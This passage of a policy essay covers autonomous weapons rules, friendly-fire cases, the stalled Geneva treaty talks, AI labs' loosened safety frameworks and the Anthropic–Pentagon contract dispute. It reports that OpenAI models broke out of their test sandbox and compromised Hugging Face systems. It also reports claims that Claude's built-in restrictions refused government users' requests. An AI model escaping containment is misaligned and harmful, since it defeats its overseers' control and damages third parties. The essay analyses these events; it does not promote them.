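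Many weapons do not require review by these officials. The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons or unarmed vehicles. It also exempts most semi-autonomous weapons from the review, along with supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for other weapons in cases of "urgent military need".

The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the Pentagon need not report again if a waiver lasts longer than expected. An emergency exception could therefore become normal without further notice to Congress.

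The public can see very little of how the review works. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits. Nobody outside the process can say how many weapons officials have rejected, if any.

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. As of early December, the 2023 version appears to be the latest public one. The Pentagon could have revised the directive without publishing it, because the law requires it to notify the congressional defence committees of a change, but not the public.

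### Jamming and the last few hundred metres

The pilot of a small attack drone steers it by radio, using its camera feed. Jamming tends to cut the link near the target, where the drone is low and close to enemy transmitters. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research body, estimated in May 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, and they attributed much of the loss to Russian jamming.

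One remedy is terminal guidance. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and software keeps the drone pointed at it for the rest of the flight, with or without a radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the middle of those ranges, a unit would need about 1.3 drones per hit instead of 6.7. Bondar's figures are estimates, not trial results, and companies that sell guidance modules have a commercial interest in repeating them. But even half that improvement would be a real military advantage, unlike the rate of fire that Beatty's crews thought they were gaining.

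Automating the end of a drone's flight takes fairly little control away from the pilot, who still finds, identifies and approves the target and loses only the chance to call the drone off in its last seconds. Under Directive 3000.09, such a drone would be classed as semi-autonomous. Jamming is therefore a strong reason to automate the end of the flight, but a much weaker reason to let the drone choose its own target. The case for letting it choose is stronger when the drone is sent to hunt moving targets far beyond radio range, where no pilot can mark them.

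Both armies in Ukraine also have a way around jamming that keeps a human fully in control. Since 2024 they have flown drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them, which a jammer can't affect. The operator can stop an attack until the moment of impact. However, the cable can snag, and the spool takes up weight that could have gone to explosives or battery.

There is less evidence that weapons choose their own targets in combat. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. The agency had examined wreckage containing a powerful commercial computer. This shows what the drone could carry, and perhaps what its designers hoped it would do, but not how often it attacked a target no Russian had chosen. Ukraine also had an interest in making the threat sound advanced.

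A United Nations panel wrote in 2021 that forces in Libya had used weapons, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone, that were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel didn't establish that a drone had killed anyone while working on its own, and the manufacturer denied that the Kargu-2 attacked without an operator's approval.

### Missiles that leave a minute to decide

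Defence against a salvo is where people are most obviously too slow. Suppose a ship's radar is 20 metres above the water and a missile approaches at a height of 5 metres. Because the earth curves, the radar first sees the missile at about

4.12 × (√20 + √5) ≈ 28 kilometres

A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers about 28 kilometres in 92 seconds. If eight arrive together and one officer must approve each shot, the officer has less than 12 seconds per missile, and the interceptors need part of that time to fly. If the missiles fly at 900 metres per second, the officer has less than 4 seconds for each.

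Navies accepted this reasoning decades ago. The American Phalanx gun can track and shoot at incoming missiles on its own once a crew switches it to automatic mode. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx against a missile fired from Yemen that had come within about a mile, American officials said. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second would cover that distance in a little over five seconds.

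The directive already allows for such cases by exempting the supervised defence of ships and bases from senior review. Defenders can also identify threats unusually easily, since few harmless objects fly toward a warship at that speed and height. An attacker choosing when to strike a building or a vehicle is seldom under the same pressure, so the case for automatic defence does not apply to offence.

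Even in air defence, automated weapons have killed friendly forces. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. A British inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile. The aircraft's identification signal had probably failed. The Patriot crew, cut off from their headquarters' data, had about a minute to decide and approved the shot based on the system's classification.

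The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It recommended more operator control. The designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but in 2003 the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Batteries could observe friendly aircraft millions of times in such a campaign. An error rate of one false identification per million observations would look excellent in testing, but it would produce three errors in three million observations, and any of them could lead a battery to shoot down a friendly aircraft and kill its crew.

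People also shoot down friendly aircraft by mistake without much help from automation. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both aviators ejected. It makes sense to compare a machine, a person and the two together, under the conditions each will face.

### Too few operators

One pilot normally flies one small drone, often with a navigator and someone to prepare the explosives. An army that already has more drones than trained pilots gains little from building more. In 2025 a Ukrainian officer told the *Wall Street Journal* that with software from the company Swarmer, three people could run an operation that would otherwise take nine. People chose the targets, and the drones' software determined which drones would strike and when.

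Here too, the saving came from coordination and flying. An officer rather than a manufacturer reported the threefold gain in one unit's work, which makes it more credible, but the officer was describing small groups of drones. A person supervising three drones can probably still look at each target. With thirty, they would have a tenth of the time for each, and supervision could become a formality without any change in the rules.

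### Operators who approve what the machine proposes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions too readily. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, volunteers monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid that was usually right. Those with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to report, and they followed its wrong advice even when other instruments that they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

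Training may help, though knowing more about AI does not always improve people's judgement of when to trust it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public working at a screen, without pressure from a commander.

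In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* published accounts of the war in Gaza by six unnamed intelligence officers, who described Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male. The officers said that checks had found the system wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that its analysts examined each target independently.

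If the officers' figures are right, a reviewer working at that speed would approve up to 180 people an hour, about 18 of them wrongly marked. A ten-minute check would catch more errors but cover only six people an hour. Human control at the approval step therefore slows targeting, which is why a headquarters that wants more targets will shorten the check long before abolishing it.

Bad information can also lead a conscientious reviewer to approve the wrong target. On the first day of the American campaign against Iran in 2026, a missile hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, most of them young girls. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports speculation that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had played a part. The technology scholar Kevin Baker put more of the blame on Maven, the military's targeting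 software, and on the officials behind it. By his account, Maven relied on data at least ten years old, from when the school was still part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Baker wrote that people had "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal". This is one scholar's reconstruction. If it is right, an approving officer who saw the same outdated entry would have had no reason to object.

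At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI may produce targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A law that requires a human to approve every strike would fix this only if it also guaranteed that person enough time and a source of information other than the software's own display.

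### Why commanders want to keep control

Soldiers have practical reasons, as well as legal and moral ones, for wanting a human involved. Unreliable weapons endanger the side that fires them. The 2012 directive aimed to reduce failures that lead to "unintended engagements", and the causes it listed, as quoted by FAS, include coding errors, lost communications and enemy cyber attacks. An enemy who learns how a classifier works can also paint, cover or heat objects to fool it. Attacks on decoys waste ammunition, and troops stop trusting a weapon that attacks their own side.

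Commanders also want to decide what their forces do. A drone that opens fire on its own can reveal a position, spoil an ambush or break a ceasefire. Trump's June order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command" and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it. The administration was impatient with restrictions but had its own reasons to keep that requirement.

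The claim that autonomous weapons could cause escalation is harder to test. In 2020 Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, described a war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. The two sides' machines responded to each other before anyone could ask whether the first incident was an accident. A single game with invented forces can show how this might happen, but not how likely it is.

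Ray Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues for human judgment from experience, starting with a 27-hour firefight that his Ranger platoon fought in eastern Afghanistan in August 2009. His title concedes that people also make mistakes. The US government has used human error to argue for automation. Its 2018 paper for the treaty talks argued that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians. Both positions can be right, since a machine may aim better than a tired soldier but be worse at recognizing people who aren't the enemy.

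### Rivals who will not wait

American officials have long said that they might have to build autonomous weapons if competitors do. The June memorandum says that competitors already use such technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". It names no country or incident. The V2U gives the claim some support in Russia's case, but the public evidence falls well short of showing that a rival has gained an advantage by removing people from decisions about targets.

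In the *Strategic Preemption* model, the belief that a rival will go ahead regardless can drive policy even if the evidence is poor. Imitation in Ukraine has been more reassuring. When one army's fibre-optic drones proved hard to stop, the other soon copied them. Rivals do follow each other quickly, but they copy whatever works, and in that case it was a device that preserved human control.

*Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) discusses how to carry out legal reviews of weapons when battlefield technology changes faster than military institutions. If a drone's software changes every few weeks and a new review takes months, a unit at war will either fly the old version or skip the review. Faster testing would reduce the performance lost to the constraint without removing it, much as Grant's drill did on Lion.

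### Washington in 2026

The Pentagon's AI strategy memo of 9 January said that "speed wins" and ranked slow adoption as a greater danger than imperfect alignment. It told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which soon led to a contract dispute with Anthropic. In June, Bloomberg reported that the military had revised its targeting doctrine, the procedure staffs use to nominate, check and approve targets. The presidential memorandum of the same month ordered both the update of Directive 3000.09 and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

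Congress, by contrast, began moving toward tighter limits. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat and former Navy combat pilot, won committee approval in June for provisions in the annual defence bill that would require "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, traces most of the text to a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and substantial portions to Kelly's own bill. The provisions would require that operators can supervise a weapon and shut it down, and that the system records how it selected targets. They would also create a register of failures and near misses, and forbid AI to decide on a nuclear launch.

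O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that the amendment would block the removal of humans from the chain of decisions that leads to a strike. That reading is generous, because the bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* observes, does not spell out what such judgment would look like. Basumallik and colleagues add that it leaves unclear what would happen to the existing waiver. The amendment would still matter, because a secretary of defense can rewrite a directive but not a statute. The Pentagon's test office would have to check that the weapons work as intended, and the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

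The committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it, citing its $1.15 trillion cost and the war with Iran. On 14 July a motion to begin debate failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). The House passed its own version by 216 to 212 (Breaking Defense, 2026). That version directs the Pentagon to update its policy but leaves it more discretion. In early December, the House Armed Services Committee's document page for the bill, *FY27 NDAA Resources*, still listed no compromise between the two versions, so Kelly's provisions had apparently not become law.

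Meanwhile, the Pentagon was building an organisation to use the weapons. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating its commander and 1 October 2027 for its first operating capability. A new command needs legislation (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Senate bill would permit one, but under the memo the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if there is no law.

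The command's approved mission includes building cheap unmanned forces quickly and "winning the cost exchange", meaning that losses should cost the enemy more. A command whose success depends on numbers and price will feel the shortage of operators more than most and will have a motive to ask for waivers, although its aim doesn't require taking humans out of targeting decisions. In October, a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force rejected "a slow-moving bureaucracy" in a statement quoted in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026).

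A congressional watchdog reported in October that military AI projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects it surveyed included target-recognition systems. The guidelines are broader than Directive 3000.09, so the finding doesn't prove that any weapon violated the directive.

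### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose five protocols cover particular kinds of weapon. A formal group of government experts took over the talks in 2017. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. In the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, 166 states voted in December 2024 for a resolution to continue work on the subject, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

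The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted it within a year. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording through the last two nights:

| Time | Wording under discussion |
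|---|---|
| Early in the week | "Negotiate" a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts that would presumably become a protocol, then the same without the presumption |
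| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold favours a treaty and relied partly on what delegates said outside closed meetings, so the motives he reports are less certain than the texts. Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

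The change of verb matters because a mandate to negotiate a protocol commits states to bargaining over binding rules, even if they later fail to agree, whereas a mandate to "elaborate an instrument" commits them to producing a document. The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The parties have thus put off the main question until the drafting ends, when any of them will still be able to block a decision.

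Jurist, a legal news service, describes the countries' positions. The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. It had earlier promoted a political declaration on responsible military AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort for a binding protocol because they believed the existing laws were not written with automated targeting in mind.

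The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, omits that some were only open to negotiating one. If all 98 are parties to the convention, they make up 77% of its parties.

The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and repeated its call for rules that preserve meaningful human control. Ambassador Julien Thöni of Switzerland, who presided, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. They said the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The Swiss were right that the group now has a task and an end date, which it could have lost. But Thöni had just brought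 128 governments to an agreement and was unlikely to call it a failure.

### Why the veto matters

Suppose the strictness of a treaty's rules is rated from 0 to 10. If most governments would accept a 7 but one would accept no more than a 1, a majority vote can produce a 7, while consensus can produce at most a 1. The governments with the lowest limits are likely to be those that expect the greatest advantage from the weapons, because they would lose more from a restriction. Consensus therefore lets the governments whose conduct a treaty most needs to change decide how strict it can be.

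A reasonable argument for requiring consensus is that a treaty without the United States and Russia would not bind two of the armies most able to build these weapons, and governments that did join might fear fighting at a disadvantage. Consensus ensures that the major powers accept any rule on these weapons. So far, however, it has prevented any rule from being adopted, and a state that wants delay can get it by objecting to a single verb, without arguing against human control.

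Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons can negotiate it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Governments did this with the 1997 landmine ban, after the convention's consensus talks had produced weaker limits. Most countries joined the ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and several European states bordering Russia have since withdrawn. An autonomous weapons treaty made the same way could set a standard and put pressure on countries outside it, but its members would have to accept limits that powerful neighbours did not.

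## AI developers' own limits under pressure from rivals and from the Pentagon

AI developers have set limits on themselves that no treaty, and until recently no law, required. Some cover what a company will train or release, and these come under pressure when a rival releases first. Others restrict how customers may use the product, and in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that its suppliers drop these restrictions. Much of the wording is on record because the companies published their promises and the Pentagon dispute went to court.

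A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which safeguards it will have in place at each level of model capability. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published its first in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

Fortune (2025) recounts that OpenAI's first framework barred the release of any model that posed more than a "medium risk". In April 2025 the company dropped the lower risk levels and kept two levels of capability. A model has High capability if it significantly worsens an existing route to severe harm, and Critical capability if it opens a new one. OpenAI promises to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a model at either level.

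The "Marginal risk" section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its own requirements for a high-risk capability if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a system with that capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

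The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model prevent less harm once attackers can use another, unprotected model. Similarly, in Tan's race model, a disaster that a rival will risk anyway does not affect a competitor's decision.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is a weak limit if the rival is careless. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 60% (both figures are invented), OpenAI could drop to 61% and still be more protective, but the share of dangerous requests getting through would rise nearly eightfold, from 5% to 39%. The main limit on the reduction is OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk, which depends on whether the people making those requests would have gone to the rival anyway.

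Rivals' conduct also affects OpenAI's ordinary reviews. Whenever its safety advisers assess a model's safeguards, they consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. OpenAI's conditions for lowering its requirements do not apply to that step. The advisers give their recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides.

By then the other two developers had published similar exceptions. In a footnote to its October 2024 policy, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

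Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, reach their title's conclusion by distinguishing what the policy requires from what it permits. ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought the new version clearly better than the old but not "much of a commitment", because it rarely states how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. This vagueness may matter more than the competitor clause, because a company that can decide for itself what counts as "sufficiently" minimised risk has little need to invoke an exception it must announce publicly.

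### What Anthropic changed in its promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

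Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own plans include keeping its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons and publishing a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

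An appendix still contains Anthropic's promise to delay, but the promise now depends on competitors. It applies to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic roughly defines as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
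| Every competitor with such a model can make that strong argument | Delay as needed until its own protections match or exceed theirs |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor goes ahead with weak safeguards | None |

Anthropic once promised to stop if its own safeguards were inadequate. It now makes no such promise when a careless rival is close behind, a situation the appendix doesn't list, and that omission is the main change. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts this pattern, in which a leader can maintain only as much safety as its lead allows. In April Anthropic added what it called a clarification, a sentence saying that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this doesn't require it to pause.

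Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. It gave up the promise in anticipation of this situation, which it acknowledged had not yet arisen.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it harder to argue that others should act. The US government had turned against regulation. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone, since a RAND report calls the highest level of protection against model theft "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the future requirements so loosely that it could easily comply, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

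Anthropic also reports that the safeguards it introduced in May 2025, including software that blocks requests about biological weapons, proved feasible "at reasonable costs" and that some competitors adopted similar ones. This complicates the company's argument, because going first did not leave it at an obvious disadvantage for that level of danger. But the argument is about later, more expensive safeguards, so experience can't yet confirm or refute it.

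Critics focused on trust. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on its own judgment of which arguments were reasonable. In an online discussion of the policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled Anthropic employees describing the old policy as binding more than a dozen times and inviting him to hold the company to it. This is one person's memory of private conversations, but employees, customers and officials may have relied on the promise in decisions they cannot now reverse.

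Anthropic had already loosened details of its safety policy. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each danger level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated its stricter safeguards, it stopped requiring its security to withstand sophisticated insiders. The company gave a technical reason for each change, and some are persuasive, such as its complaint that constant testing left less time for better testing. But it did not need outside approval for any of them.

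### A slowdown at OpenAI

OpenAI's conduct in summer 2026 was more cautious than its competitor clause required. During internal security tests, its models had broken out of their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. New monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered.

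This is an unusually clear measurement of lost performance, and OpenAI accepted the loss while its rivals kept working. But the company had just suffered an embarrassing failure, so the episode doesn't show that it would slow down for a danger that had not yet materialised.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to reach that level. In 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. In August 2026, when it had preliminary evidence that Astra had reached that level, OpenAI was still promising to update the framework.

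### Attempts to bind every developer at once

If each company fears stopping alone, the obvious remedy is a rule that covers all of them. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice for an employee than pausing is for a company, but the letter shows that many people inside these companies want a way for companies to show restraint together, not only individually.

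In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed a law for the leading developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

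OpenAI had moved in a similar direction. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports pacing through joint action by developers and government measures to change incentives and make monitoring easier.

According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry steers regulation to its own advantage. The suspicion is reasonable when market leaders ask for rules, because a $20 million assessment is trivial for a company with $20 billion in revenue but prohibitive for one with $40 million. But Amodei's proposals are for the leading developers, and Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller ones unnecessary burdens. A waiting period would also delay whoever was ahead and give followers time to catch up. Whether the law entrenched the leaders would depend on where Congress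 set the threshold and who appointed the evaluators.

The White House preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force and refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations. Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

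On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the agreement includes promises of outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta, which had signed the White House accord, did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did the United States or China.

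Neither agreement penalizes a company that breaks it. In the models of repeated competition, restraint can survive without a court to enforce it if rivals can see a breach and respond, so the shared alerts may be the more useful promise. Their value will depend largely on how quickly and candidly the companies send them.

Microsoft is trying to present restraint as a selling point. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and success at a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. A bank or hospital might well pay for such a model, much as the firms in Tsoy's model spend on safety because errors lose them customers. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in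 training, and it planned to wait until 2027 before using a revised version to guide development.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

Customers can also see a supplier's limits as a defect, as the Pentagon did. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputed.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for them were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

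That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those two. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January strategy memo extended the "any lawful use" demand to every AI supplier.

Amodei argued in emails to the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic was concerned that AI made things possible that existing law was not written to address. The reliability argument could lapse as models improve, but better models would make it more pressing to decide whether "lawful" is an adequate standard for surveillance.

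The two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts and had no technical way to enforce its terms. Claude's trained refusals are a separate constraint that is part of the model, so they would remain even if both sides removed every usage limit from the contract.

### From deadline to designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's revised safety framework took effect. The revision dropped one of Anthropic's limits on itself, and in the same week the company refused to drop two limits on the Pentagon's use of its AI. The court's account does not connect the meeting to the revision, and the framework covers catastrophic risks, not military contract terms.

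According to an undisputed account of the meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive military systems. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model without the limits. Judge Lin later noted that by making this second threat, Hegseth treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

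Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even unrelated business.

Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote down the Pentagon's reasons afterwards in a four-page memo dated 2 March, warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

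The designation put far more than the $200 million agreement at risk. Anthropic gave the courts evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the worked example of the firm with a safety device, an inspector fines the owner who disables it. Here the government penalized the company that kept its constraint, so a purely commercial supplier would keep such a constraint only if it expected correspondingly greater harm from dropping it.

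### The government's case

A commander has to know what a tool will do before lives depend on it. Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The court noted that restrictions built into Claude had already stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

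Contract limits can cause trouble even if no software enforces them. Military lawyers would have to decide in the middle of a campaign whether a drone that chooses among approved targets counts as "lethal autonomous warfare", even though specialists disagree about where that category begins. A unit under fire also can't wait for a supplier to approve an exception, but according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told the department at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get one.

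The question of authority is at least as serious. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can easily overrule a private company's terms. If each supplier wrote its own rules of war, the armed forces would have to follow differing sets of rules that no elected official had approved. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) to a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses". He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

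The evidence that Anthropic might suddenly shut down a model was much weaker. Anthropic's uncontradicted evidence showed that it could not access, alter or switch off a model once the military had deployed it. The government backed away from its claim that a "backdoor" existed and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. The refusal that the government's lawyers repeatedly cited happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. A model trained to refuse some requests could still fail a soldier, but deleting a contract clause wouldn't remove that training. Testing each model before use is better protection, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers already did this.

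An "any lawful use" clause also gives elected lawmakers less control than it seems to. The main American limit on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which a defense secretary can rewrite without a vote in Congress. A supplier that accepts the clause therefore agrees in advance to whatever the rules become.

The Pentagon was free to buy from someone else, as Judge Lin emphasised, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The government's argument justifies ending the contract, but not obviously forbidding a maker of military boots to use Claude for its payroll, as Hegseth's order did.

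### Why two courts disagreed

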